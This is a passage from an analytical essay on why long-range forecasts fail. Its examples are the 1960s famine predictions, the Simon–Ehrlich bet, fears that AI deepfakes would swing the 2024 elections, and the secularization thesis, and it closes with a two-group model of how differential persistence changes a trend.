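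Open-ended research will be better evidence about capability than longer time horizons on checkable software tasks, which both sides expect. Another year of productivity growth near 2 percent won't decide the matter either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, and METR's staff begin to use evaluations that an AI designed, the gap between the two kinds of task is closing and the 2027 forecast becomes much more plausible. If reviewers keep rejecting such work through 2027 while horizons pass a hundred hours or more, the forecast was based on mistaking progress on one kind of task for progress on all of them.

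A superhuman AI researcher would still leave the question about institutions open, because it is a capability and the first two stages of the drug example would remain separate. The evidence on that question is how long human organizations take, as measured by the years from a promising drug to an approved one, or by productivity growth in hospitals, construction and government offices. If AI takes over its own research and these measures do not improve for several years, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about society even if Lifland and colleagues were right about the laboratories. If the measures improve sharply within a year or two, before anyone has reformed the institutions, the bottlenecks were weaker than Kapoor and colleagues think.

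## Leaving out people's response: famine forecasts and AI election forecasts

Unlike the American demographers, the famine forecasters of the late 1960s extended a trend that nearly held. They expected world population to keep growing at about 2 percent a year, and for two decades it almost did. Their mistake was to infer mass starvation from that growth, which would follow only if farmers, traders, parents and governments didn't change their behavior as food ran short. Forecasts that AI-made falsehoods would sway the 2024 elections relied on a similar assumption.

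### What the Paddocks and Ehrlich predicted

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired State Department official, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. The World Socialist Movement's *Threat of Famine*, an October 1968 review, summarizes their argument that farm output in poor countries had almost stopped growing, death rates were falling, birth rates stayed high, and nearly half the people were under fifteen. The brothers accepted that food output could rise greatly and birth rates fall greatly, but saw no prospect of either happening in time. They knew of the high-yielding wheat that the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed, but thought it would not be enough. They therefore proposed that the United States sort hungry countries the way army doctors sort the wounded, sending food to Pakistan and Tunisia but not to India, Egypt and Haiti, which they considered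 beyond saving.

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, reached the same view of India. In December 1967 he wrote in *New Scientist* that hundreds of millions of people would starve between 1970 and 1985 whatever anyone did, according to a Reuters report in the Montreal Gazette, *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967). His book, *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), followed a few months later and had sold more than two million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation. The first edition placed the famines in the 1970s, and the revised edition of 1971 placed them in "the 1970s and 1980s". In the revised edition, Ehrlich put the toll at ten million or more in every year of the 1970s, most of them children, and added that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate".

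These forecasts can be checked because they have dates and numbers. The population half was fairly accurate. Ehrlich gave a doubling time of about 35 years, which would take the world from 3.7 billion people in 1970 to 5.5 billion in 1990. The actual figure was about 5.3 billion. An error of 3 or 4 percent over twenty years is about as small as the UN's errors for the world total.

### How many people died

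*Historic Famines* (2025), from the World Peace Foundation, a research group at Tufts University, lists famines that killed 100,000 people or more. The table totals these deaths by decade, spreading each famine's deaths evenly over its years. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) uses the same method for every famine except China's.

| Period | Famine deaths | Deadliest famines |
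|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 16 million | Soviet Union, China |
| 1940s | 25 million | wartime Soviet Union, China, Bengal, Java |
| 1950s and 1960s | 37 million | China, 1958–62 (36 million) |
| 1970s | 3.8 million | Bangladesh, Cambodia |
| 1980s | 1.6 million | Ethiopia |
| 1990s | 0.9 million | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | 0.5 million | eastern Congo, Darfur |
| 2010s | 1.1 million | Nigeria, Somalia |
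| 2020–24 | at least 1.2 million | Central African Republic, Tigray |

Death tolls for individual famines are uncertain. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* gives about 30 million for the Chinese famine. But no plausible correction would make Ehrlich's forecast correct. He predicted at least 100 million deaths in the 1970s, about 26 times the number in the table.

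Ehrlich also predicted that the world death rate would rise, and it fell. His forecast therefore fails even if he meant hunger in general, including deaths that no list of famines counts, such as that of a malnourished child who catches measles in an ordinary year. In *Doom and Demography*, the political economist Nicholas Eberstadt cites UN estimates that infant deaths fell from 156 per 1,000 births in the early 1950s to 57 at the start of this century. Over the same period, life expectancy rose from under 47 years to more than 65.

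The causes of the famines that did happen fit the theory poorly too. The Khmer Rouge starved Cambodia, and a wartime blockade starved Biafra. Bangladesh in 1974, a crowded country hit by floods, looks most like what the forecasters had in mind, but food available per person did not fall there, according to research that Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) summarizes. Buyers and traders expected a shortage after the floods and hoarded rice, and the price rose beyond what laborers could pay. The Foundation also lists an American cut in food aid among the causes. Even the Chinese famine, the deadliest on the list and less than a decade old when Ehrlich wrote, resulted from government policy.

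### What people did instead

**Seeds, water and fertilizer.** Plant breeders had produced short, stiff-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertilizer. The World Food Prize gives these figures for Asia:

| Asia | 1960 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat land under the new varieties | 0% | 20% | 84% |
| Rice land under the new varieties | 0% | 20% | 74% |
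| Irrigated land (hectares) | 87 million | 106 million | 175 million |
| Fertilizer (tons) | 2 million | 10 million | 70 million |
| Grain harvest (tons) | 309 million | 463 million | 962 million |

The harvest tripled while Asia's population grew about 2.2 times, so there was roughly 40 percent more grain per person. Across all developing countries, wheat yields rose 208 percent and rice yields 109 percent between 1960 and 2000, according to *The Role of Vegetable Genetic Resources in Nutrition Security and Vegetable Breeding*.

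India, which both books treated as beyond help, changed fastest. Its wheat harvest rose from 12.3 million tons in 1965 to 20.1 million in 1970, according to The Tribune's *Remembering Father of Green Revolution*. That is about 10 percent a year, while the population grew by a little over 2 percent a year. The 1965 harvest was a bumper crop, so the increase was not a recovery from drought. India was self-sufficient in wheat by 1972. Ehrlich's revised edition still described food production in poor countries as falling a little further behind population growth every year.

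**Prices and trade.** A shortage raises the price of grain, which encourages farmers to grow more and traders to bring it in. This response worked badly in Bangladesh, but over the long run supply more than kept up. Eberstadt reports that the inflation-adjusted prices of corn, wheat and rice each fell by more than 70 percent between 1900 and 1998, while the number of people eating them nearly quadrupled. Trade also needs roads and railways. Our World in Data compares two famines in northern China that began in similar weather. The first killed 9 to 13 million people in the 1870s, and the second killed about half a million in the 1920s, after better transport had made prompt relief possible.

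Food aid was also part of people's response. After the droughts of 1965 and 1966, India avoided famine by importing nearly 10 million tons of wheat in a single year, most of it American. Ehrlich and the Paddocks wanted to stop this aid.

**Smaller families.** Ehrlich saw "no sign" that most poor countries were moving towards low birth rates, and he dismissed the small drops that encouraged others. The world population growth rate was peaking as he wrote. By the early 2000s women in Delhi, the city whose crowds had frightened him into writing the book, were having too few children to replace themselves. But the world's population in 1990 was only about 0.2 billion lower than if it had doubled every 35 years, so smaller families can explain little of why hundreds of millions did not starve before then.

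**Public health.** Both books treated falling death rates as the source of the problem, since every child saved is another person to feed. But the vaccines and clean water that lowered death rates also make food crises less deadly, because famines kill largely through infections that a hungry body cannot fight. Children under five usually account for half to two-thirds of the extra deaths.

These responses could partly replace one another, so the forecast probably didn't fail because of one lucky invention. *Genetic Basis and Breeding Perspectives of Grain Iron and Zinc Enrichment* cites an estimate that without the new crop varieties, people would have eaten 5 percent fewer calories and food prices would have been 19 percent higher. *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* puts the loss of calories at 11 to 13 percent. The loss is much smaller than the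 gain in yields because higher prices would have led farmers to plough more land and countries to import more food. An average loss of 10 percent would still have been very hard on people who already ate too little.

The forecasters had considered how people might respond but dismissed the response as too slow, and for a few years their pessimism looked reasonable. Grain prices jumped in 1973 and 1974, close to the date in the Paddocks' title. Famines still happen, as the last rows of the first table show, but war and siege cause almost all the recent ones, and new kinds of wheat can't end those.

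### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, argued that a shortage of a material makes people search for new supplies, invent substitutes, recycle and use less, until the material ends up cheaper than before. In 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich, with the scientists John Holdren and John Harte, chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

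Textbooks and newspaper columns have since used the bet as proof that scarcity is not a problem. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) calculated who would have won the same bet starting in each year for which they had prices. Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the 98 ten-year windows between 1900 and 2007, with an average gain of 10.5 percent. The 1980s were among the fifteen worst decades he could have picked. Over 25-year windows, he would have won 59 percent.

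HumanProgress, a website that shares Simon's outlook, published a reply that divides the metal prices by blue-collar workers' hourly pay instead of by consumer prices. By this measure, Simon wins 54 percent of 110 windows. If a metal's price rises faster than consumer prices but more slowly than wages, the metal becomes more expensive relative to other goods, but a worker needs less time to earn it.

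Neither percentage is strong evidence. The ten-year windows starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years, so a century of prices provides only about ten separate trials. In an earlier study of separate decades, Simon would have won five of ten by large margins. Metal prices swing with recessions, wars and cartels, and a single decade is too short to show the underlying trend. The bet also didn't test anything about food, although people often cite it against the famine forecast. Eberstadt's century of grain prices is much better evidence for Simon's side.

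### Did the warnings prevent the famine?

Ehrlich later conceded part of the error, telling Publishers Weekly around the book's fortieth anniversary that farming advances such as the green revolution "have been more successful than we expected". But he and his wife Anne, who worked on the book with him, also defended it in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), crediting it with drawing attention to population and calling its basic message more important than ever. Defenders of famous warnings often go further and argue that people averted the disaster by heeding the warning.

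Some forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that their publication leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), lists several. Programmers repaired the date fault that threatened computers on 1 January 2000, and governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But anyone whose forecast failed can claim that it was self-defeating, so the claim needs a test.

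Mexico's wheat program began in the 1940s, the International Rice Research Institute opened in 1960, and India was planting the new wheat on a large scale by the time Ehrlich's article appeared, so his warning cannot have caused that work. Older fears of hunger did help persuade American foundations to pay for the research. The defence that warnings prompted the response therefore fits the general alarm of the 1940s and 1950s better than the two famous books.

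It also matters what the forecaster asked for, because a warning deserves credit when people avoid the harm by doing roughly what it called for. The ozone warnings described what would happen unless we stopped using certain chemicals, and governments phased them out. Ehrlich and the Paddocks wrote that crash programs could not prevent the famines, but they did. The authors mainly wanted population control, which did little for the food supply of the 1970s, and an end to food aid for India, which would have made a famine there more likely.

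The best test compares places that heeded a warning with places that did not. Italy spent little on the Year 2000 computer bug and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the alarm was excessive, though Italian firms also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had repaired. Brazil's birth rate fell steeply without a national program to lower it, while India acted on the alarm about population. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how American foundations helped build population control into the Indian state. During the emergency Indira Gandhi declared in 1975, officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure. A large response to a warning can do harm without preventing the disaster.

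### AI and the elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024*, in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. Nearly three billion people would be able to vote in that period. AI was a main reason for the worry, since anyone could now fake a politician's voice for a few dollars. Many commentators went further and expected such fakes to decide close elections.

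The forecast assumes that fakes become cheap to make, so there are more of them, so more voters see them, believe them and vote differently. Only the first two steps concern technology. Suppose a tenth of voters see a fake and it changes the vote of one in a hundred of them. Then 0.1 percent of voters switch sides and the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

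Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated of an opposition leader apparently discussing rigging the vote. His party lost, but polls had been close, so nobody can say whether the recording changed the result. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices in unsolicited robocalls were illegal, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

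Studies after the elections found less than the warnings had implied. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), examined every case that *Wired* magazine had collected worldwide. Half involved no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that people could have made material similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI fakes had changed the US election result, but noted that researchers had too little data on voters' behavior to be sure. All of this evidence covers only fakes that somebody noticed, misses private messages, and doesn't measure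 votes.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the effect was small because people who want false stories that flatter their side have long had more than they can read, so extra supply changes little. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this argument before the elections, in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). On this view, the forecasters made Ehrlich's mistake of assuming that the effect of a fast-growing quantity on people would grow in proportion.

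Critics reply that demand is not fixed. In *Misinformation Poses a Bigger Threat to Democracy Than You Might Think*, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2024) point to the false claim that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election, which politicians spread and which led to the attack on the Capitol. A falsehood that only a minority believes can still do great damage. Newer experiments also show that AI can persuade. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. But taking part in an experiment is different from seeking out a partisan chatbot at home, so demand may still be the bottleneck. That would change if people routinely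 asked chatbots about politics.

The defence that warnings led people to prevent the predicted harm is stronger here than in Ehrlich's case. In February 2024, after the warnings about AI, twenty technology companies signed a pledge against election deepfakes that roughly matched the measures those warnings had proposed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused some 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. But if deceivers could have produced the same material cheaply without AI, blocking the AI tools cannot explain much of why the predicted disruption did not happen.

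### Where the comparison with famine is weak

People can make money by ending a grain shortage, because wheat sells for more when it is scarce. Nobody earns much by correcting a false story, and a platform may earn more by spreading it. The response to AI falsehoods therefore depends more on laws, volunteers and the goodwill of companies, which can withdraw it.

The tools also keep improving. The evidence from 2024 concerns that year's voice copies, images and chatbots, and much better ones were available by the US midterms of November 2026. Counting fakes would again be a poor way to judge their effect. It would be more useful to know how many voters saw a false story without belonging to a group that already believed it, and how many acted on what a chatbot told them. A voter who asks a chatbot where to vote already wants the information, so a wrong answer can keep them from voting without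 changing their political views.

Trust may change more slowly than votes, with no election-night result to check. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested one way this could happen in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologized. These false denials worked against written reports but hardly at all against video. If voters learn that video is easy to fake, denials could start to work against real recordings too, even in a year when nobody circulated a convincing fake.

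## Generalizing from a few societies: the secularization thesis

Like the famine forecasters, the sociologists of the 1960s who expected religion to die out began with a real trend. Churchgoing was falling in Western Europe, and they attributed this to modern life weakening belief. They expected the same to happen in every society that modernized. Most of the world did not follow Western Europe, but part of their forecast has since come true, even in the United States, which their critics had treated as the clearest counterexample.

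### What the sociologists claimed

The secularization thesis is the claim that modernization necessarily makes societies and individuals less religious. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, scholars first developed full theories of it in the 1960s, and the most prominent of these scholars was the sociologist Peter Berger.

Supporters relied on several mechanisms. One was rationalization, in which people who explain and manage events through science and calculation have fewer occasions to ask for supernatural help. A farmer with fertilizer and crop insurance depends less on prayer for the harvest. Another was differentiation, in which separate institutions take over work that a church once did. When schools, hospitals, courts and welfare offices all run without clergy, a person can live a whole life without needing the church for anything practical. Berger added pluralism.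 Villagers with only one church take belief for granted, but people in a city with dozens of faiths, and neighbors who have none, come to see their faith as a choice they can abandon.

Each mechanism is plausible, but a forecast for the whole world also requires assuming that these mechanisms work in much the same way everywhere and that no strong force counteracts them.

Anthony Wallace, an American anthropologist, made that assumption openly in his 1966 textbook *Religion: An Anthropological View*. He wrote that the "evolutionary future of religion is extinction", though it might take several hundred years, and he thought it a law of culture that science always wins when it competes with religion. Berger gave a date, telling the *New York Times* that by the 21st century believers would probably survive "only in small sects, huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture". The article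 appeared on 25 February 1968 under the headline "A Bleak Outlook Is Seen for Religion". The sociologist Rodney Stark quotes both men in a history of such forecasts in *Secularization, R.I.P.* Thomas Woolston, an English freethinker, expected in about 1710 that Christianity would be gone by 1900. In 1822 Thomas Jefferson expected every young man then living in the United States to die a Unitarian. Later writers mostly said "soon" instead of giving dates, which made their forecasts harder to check.

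Scholars often credit the thesis to the founders of sociology, which makes it look better established than it was. Gülalp (2025), in *Revisiting the classics on secularization theory*, argues that this attribution is a myth. Émile Durkheim wrote in 1893 that religion covered an ever smaller part of social life, but by 1912 he saw something eternal in it. Karl Marx thought religion would last as long as the suffering that made workers need it, and he saw capitalism as a cause of that suffering. The confident version of the thesis became prominent only after 1945, when many social scientists expected all countries to modernize along similar lines.

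### A small and unusual sample

In 1968 the best evidence of religious decline came from Western Europe, which had about a tenth of the world's people then and has about a twentieth now. Nobody had comparable figures for most other countries. The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, goes back only to 1981, as does its European counterpart.

Even a dozen European countries were not independent tests of the thesis, because nearly all had a Christian history and one dominant church, and most built welfare states in the same decades. A cause peculiar to Europe would have shown up in all of them at once. The United States was the one large case that could separate the effects of modernization from those of European history, since it was at least as modern and had no national church, but Americans were much more religious than Europeans. Stark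 points out that Alexis de Tocqueville noticed this in the 1830s and concluded that the facts did not fit the theory.

The forecasters' acquaintances were unusual too. The National Catholic Register's *Secularization's Dying Days* quotes Berger's description of a secular European intellectual who feels at home in the University of Texas faculty club, then turns on the radio or drives across town and is shocked. Berger says that intellectuals who travel mostly meet other intellectuals, and "can easily fall into the misconception that these people reflect the overall society". A sociologist in 1968 could therefore have checked the thesis against colleagues from several continents and found it confirmed each time.

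### Berger changes his mind

As early as 1974, Berger wrote that many observers, himself included, had overestimated both how far secularization had gone and how irreversible it was. Later events made the thesis harder to defend. Gülalp lists the Iranian revolution of 1979; the Nicaraguan revolution of the same year, which drew on Catholic liberation theology; the Catholic Church's support for Solidarity in Poland; and the rise of the Christian right in the United States.

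In *Secularism in retreat* (1996), Peter Berger rejected the secularization thesis, calling a whole body of literature to which he had contributed "essentially mistaken". In 1998 he admitted to "one big mistake" in his career, according to The Christian Century's *Late scholar Peter Berger admitted 'big mistake' as sociologist of religion* (2017), and the preface to his 1999 book *The Desecularization of the World* made his change of view famous.

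Berger allowed two exceptions in 1996. Western Europe had become more secular, although he noted research suggesting that much belief survived outside the churches. The other was an international subculture of people with Western-style higher education, especially in the humanities and social sciences. He and his colleagues had drawn their evidence from these two exceptions. In 2015, Berger described the error as taking the part for the whole.

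His evidence against the thesis included 40 to 50 million evangelical Protestants in Latin America, most of them the first in their families to be evangelical. The Islamic revival was strong in modern cities, and the women who took up the veil in Egypt and Turkey were often the daughters of secular professionals. This is stronger evidence than the size of any movement, because the thesis implies that these women should have been among the least likely to do so. But most of his examples were growing movements, and their growth doesn't show how religious the whole population is.

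### Bruce's defence

The British sociologist Steve Bruce made this objection in 2001, in *The Curious Case of the Unnecessary Recantation*. Berger had been impressed that strict churches were growing while liberal ones shrank. Suppose a town has 100 churchgoers, 30 in strict churches and 70 in liberal ones, and a generation later has 35 in each. The strict churches' share of churchgoers has grown from 30 to 50 percent, but the town has 30 percent fewer churchgoers.

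Bruce and his colleague Roy Wallis also stated the thesis more narrowly, arguing that modernization reduces the social significance of religion except where religion serves another purpose, such as defending a nation against a foreign power. This accounts well for Poland, where the Church stood for national independence under communism. But the exception weakens the thesis as a forecast unless its supporters say in advance which societies will need religion for such a purpose. Berger was not persuaded, though he admired Bruce for holding out against the majority.

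Stark disputed the thesis even for Europe, arguing that medieval Europeans had rarely gone to church. He cited preachers' complaints and a survey of surviving parish churches that were too small to hold more than a fraction of the local people. If he is right, the Middle Ages were not an age of universal faith. But churchgoing has still declined since the 19th century, which is the period the thesis has to explain.

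### Three stages in 111 countries

*The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for the thesis. It uses Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 111 countries and territories between 2008 and 2023. Within each country or territory, it compares adults under 40 with adults over 40 on whether they attend services weekly, consider religion very important to them, and identify with any religion. It then ranks the countries from most to least religious, using a score that combines the three measures.

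In most countries, younger adults are less religious than older ones, and the kind of gap depends on the country's place in the ranking. Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* gives figures for Senegal and Denmark, which are near opposite ends. In Senegal, 78 percent of older adults attend services weekly and younger adults are 14 points less likely to, but nearly everyone of any age identifies as Muslim and calls religion very important. In Denmark, few people of any age attend services, but 79 percent of older adults belong to a religion, and younger adults are 26 points less likely to. Countries in the middle, including the United States, have gaps in attendance, importance and affiliation.

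Stolz and colleagues infer that religious decline runs in a fixed order, with participation falling first, then the importance people give religion, then belonging. They attribute this order to people giving up the most demanding practice first. This happens more between generations than within one person's life. Children tend to believe in what adults make sacrifices to do, so parents who teach them to pray but no longer go to services are less convincing. The children grow up thinking religion less important, and their own children see little reason to identify with it.

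A single survey cannot show whether younger adults are less religious because of their generation or because of their age. Studies of Western countries have found that the decline there comes from one generation replacing another. The order in which the measures decline also depends partly on how strict each one is. Across the 111 countries, an average of 40 percent of people attend services weekly, 54 percent call religion very important and 88 percent identify with a religion, so a general weakening would probably show up first in weekly attendance, the strictest measure.

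To study change over time, Stolz and colleagues used the 17 countries outside the former eastern bloc that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had covered at least five times. They treated each country's record as a short piece of one long S-shaped curve, placed each piece according to the country's level of religiosity, and looked for the speed at which the pieces joined up best. They estimated that the transition takes close to 250 years. Each country's survey records cover no more than 40 of those years, so the estimate assumes that countries at different points today are following one path at one speed, which Stolz and colleagues say could prove wrong. The UN's demographers make a similar assumption when they expect countries with very low birth rates to follow those where births recovered. Europe is the only region with historical evidence for the full sequence, with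 attendance beginning to drop in the 19th century and belonging in the 1960s.

Several countries do not fit:

- Russia, Georgia and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities have small age gaps, and in some the young are more religious. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to decades of state repression followed by nationalist revivals, and they say that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.
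- In Israel young adults are about as religious as their elders, partly because many of them were born to Orthodox families.
- South Africa has become more religious on all three measures.
- Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali, among the most religious countries, have hardly any gap or a reversed one. Stolz and colleagues read this as a sign that their transition has not started.

The last group fits the model, but almost any result would, because we can always count a country with no decline as one where decline has not begun. The model would be easier to test if it specified the level of income or schooling at which Ethiopia should develop a gap in attendance. Stolz and colleagues write that modernization has to pass some threshold and that nobody has yet separated the causes. Muslim-majority countries and India are in the early stage and may stay there for a long time.

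Stolz and colleagues do not expect the world to become less religious soon, even if their model is right. The most religious countries have the highest birth rates, so world religiosity could rise for decades while it falls within most countries.

### The world and American figures since 2010

Pew reported in June 2025 that the share of the world's people who identify with a religion fell from 76.7 percent in 2010 to 75.8 percent in 2020. The rest are unaffiliated, meaning that they identify with no religion, though they may hold religious beliefs. Most of them live in China, where many people who claim no religion still burn incense or visit temples, so the unaffiliated share overstates unbelief.

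The unaffiliated grew although they have few children, 1.7 per woman compared with 2.7 for Christians and 3.1 for Muslims. Pew Research Center's *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020* (2025) attributes the growth to switching, a change between a person's childhood religion and adult religion. Among people aged 18 to 54, for every 100 raised without a religion, 7.5 had taken one up and 24.2 others had become unaffiliated. For every 100 raised Christian, 17.1 had left Christianity and 5.5 others had joined. Only about one in 100 people raised Muslim or Hindu had left their religion. These rates come from surveys in 117 countries with 92 percent of the world's people and reflect several decades of switching, not just the 2010s.

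Religious affiliation fell by less than one percentage point worldwide, but by much more in some countries. Pew Research Center reports that it dropped by at least 5 points in 35 countries, including 17 points in Australia and Chile and 13 in the United States.

The decline of religion in America matters to both sides of the argument. At the end of the 1990s Stark called the American case a "devastating challenge" to the thesis, because church membership had doubled since Tocqueville's time and other measures had held steady or risen. But Stark was also extending a trend, and he wrote as Americans were starting to leave religion in large numbers, much as Campbell rebuilt his population forecast around the baby boom shortly before it ended.

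The newest American figures also give reason not to assume that fall will continue. Pew's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24 found that 62 percent of adults were Christian and 29 percent unaffiliated, and the Christian share had barely moved since 2019. But only 46 percent of the youngest adults were Christian, against 80 percent of the oldest. Unless young Americans become more religious as they age, or their children turn out more religious, the decline will resume as the older generations die. Steady yearly figures can hide large differences between generations, as annual birth rates did in the 1930s.

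### How each claim fared

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| By about 2000, only small sects of believers will remain (Berger, 1968) | Wrong. Three-quarters of people identified with a religion in 2020. |
| Modernization makes every society less religious | Unproven. Israel and much of the former Soviet bloc do not fit, and Muslim-majority countries are at most in the early stage. |
| Secularization cannot be reversed | Wrong for Russia and its neighbors, though the state had imposed much of it there. |
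| Churches lose political power and public functions | Right for Western Europe, and Stark agreed. |
| In many countries, younger generations are less religious than older ones | Right for most of the countries surveyed. |
| Supernatural belief will die out within several hundred years (Wallace, 1966) | Too early to check. |

Even if the theory is right, Berger's timing was far off. He allowed 32 years for the world to complete a process that Stolz and colleagues think takes a single country about 250. Religion did decline within many countries, as he expected, including some far from Europe, which is more than most critics in the 1990s would have granted.

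### Does automation weaken religion?

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) think AI may weaken religion in a way that industrialization did not. The share of Americans with no religion rose only from 3 to 10 percent between 1948 and 2005, then doubled by 2020. Their paper, *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, links this acceleration to robots and AI. They argue that people turn to religion partly for practical help, for example with illness or money. Earlier technology left much of that role intact, but people credit AI with almost supernatural powers, so it may compete with religion more directly.

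They tested the idea in five ways:

- Across 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3 percent a decade where industrial robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare.
- Across 110 American metropolitan areas they found a similar pattern, with faster decline where the number of robots grew faster.
- In New Zealand, they followed 69,021 people between 2009 and 2020 and found less belief in God among those whose jobs involved more AI.
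- In an Indonesian factory that was adopting AI, 238 employees answered questions over three weeks. Those who worked with AI more were less religious at the second survey, even after allowing for how religious they had been at the first.
- In an experiment, 1,400 people read about recent advances in either AI or other science. Those who read about AI reported a greater loss of religious conviction, and the effect was about five times as large among religious participants as among the rest.

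The size of the New Zealand result depends on the comparison. People in jobs with much higher AI exposure had 45 percent lower odds of believing in God. If 40 percent of people in an average job believe, about 27 percent would in the more exposed job. But programmers may have been less religious before they chose their work. When Jackson and colleagues followed the same people over time, the odds fell by only 2 percent, which would lower belief from 40 percent to 39.5 percent. They measured AI exposure by how important programming is in an occupation. Between 2009 and 2020 that mostly meant writing ordinary software, so the findings apply more to programmers than to people who use AI.

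The other studies also have limits. Countries with many robots tend to be rich and aging, and statistical controls for income and population may not remove all such differences. The experiment measured how people felt just after reading a few paragraphs, not whether anyone later stopped believing. European churchgoing began to fall a century before the first industrial robot, so automation could at most have sped up a decline that had other causes.

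The main rival explanation is that religion weakens as life becomes safer and more prosperous, an idea that *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* traces to Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart. If AI makes people richer and healthier, both explanations imply less religion. If many people lose their jobs and savings because of AI, religion should decline further on Jackson's account but recover on Norris and Inglehart's. Places where AI has displaced many workers without making them poorer, for example because of generous benefits, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

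The American plateau is a rough early test. Tens of millions of Americans began using chatbots after late 2022, and religious affiliation did not fall faster over the next year or two. That is evidence against a large, quick effect, but a slow effect through how parents raise their children would not be visible yet.

### Software as the new Western Europe

Forecasts of AI's effects on society also rely heavily on evidence from a small part of it. Software developers make up roughly 1 percent of American workers, but most of the best-known evidence about long AI tasks comes from their work, as do many accounts of working alongside AI. People at AI companies also spend their days with colleagues who use the tools more than almost anyone else, much as secular professors in 1968 spent theirs with one another.

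These insiders may still judge the technology better than outsiders do. They see models before the public does, and Todd scored company leaders' forecasts as more accurate than the public's. Professors in 1968 had no comparable advantage, since working at a university taught them little about churches in Brazil.

But the insiders' advantage is in judging capability. Whether hospitals will reorganize around such discoveries, and how many office workers will keep their jobs, depend on people whom AI developers know no better than other educated Americans do. People who expect AI to transform the world are also probably more likely to join an AI company, so the staff's high expectations may partly reflect who applied. And because colleagues read the same evidence and share an employer, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to many.

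Like Europe, software may have changed first because it is further along a path that others will follow, or because it is different. Several features made software easy for AI. The work is already text on a computer, the internet holds a vast number of examples to train on, a program can test the result, mistakes are usually easy to undo, and developers can adopt a tool without a license or a regulator's approval. Legal drafting has the text and many of the examples, but no automatic test, and a mistake may surface only years later in court. Home nursing has almost none of these features. Anyone who extends the software trend to law should therefore explain what will replace the automatic test, and anyone who extends it to nursing needs a separate argument about robots.

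It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, as Stark did when he took the persistence of American religion as proof that modern societies need not secularize. The number of Americans without a religion then doubled within about two decades. Low use of AI in law or nursing today is similarly weak evidence that its use there will stay low.

Records from the next occupations to change would be better evidence than either extension. If AI agents begin to finish whole jobs in accounting or legal drafting, and workers there reorganize around them within a year or two of the same change in software, software is probably an early case of a general change. If the agents can do the work but firms still give it to people several years later, the software trend is a poor guide to when other occupations will change, even if they eventually change in the same direction.

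## Ignoring who persists: how groups that resist a trend can change it

The sociologists who expected religion to disappear saw average religiosity falling and assumed it would keep falling. But the average covers groups that differ in how many children they have and how many of those children stay in the group. Because of this differential persistence, some groups become a larger share of the population over time, which changes the average trend. A decline can slow or stop even if nobody who left comes back.

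### A model with two groups

A hypothetical population has 50 religious people and 50 secular people. Religious women have about 2.5 children each, enough for their group to multiply by 1.2 each generation if none of them left, but 30 percent of those children become secular as adults. No one switches from secular to religious. Secular women have about 1.6 children each, so without people joining from the religious group, the secular group would shrink to 0.76 of its size each generation.

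After one generation the religious group has had 60 children and kept 42. The secular group has had 38 and gained the 18 who left, for a total of 56. The religious share has fallen from 50 percent to 42.9 percent. A forecaster who extended that drop in a straight line would expect religion to vanish in seven generations.

| Generation | Straight line from the first step | 30% of children leave | 40% of children leave |
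|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 35.7% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 23.7% | 8.8% |
| Eventually | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |

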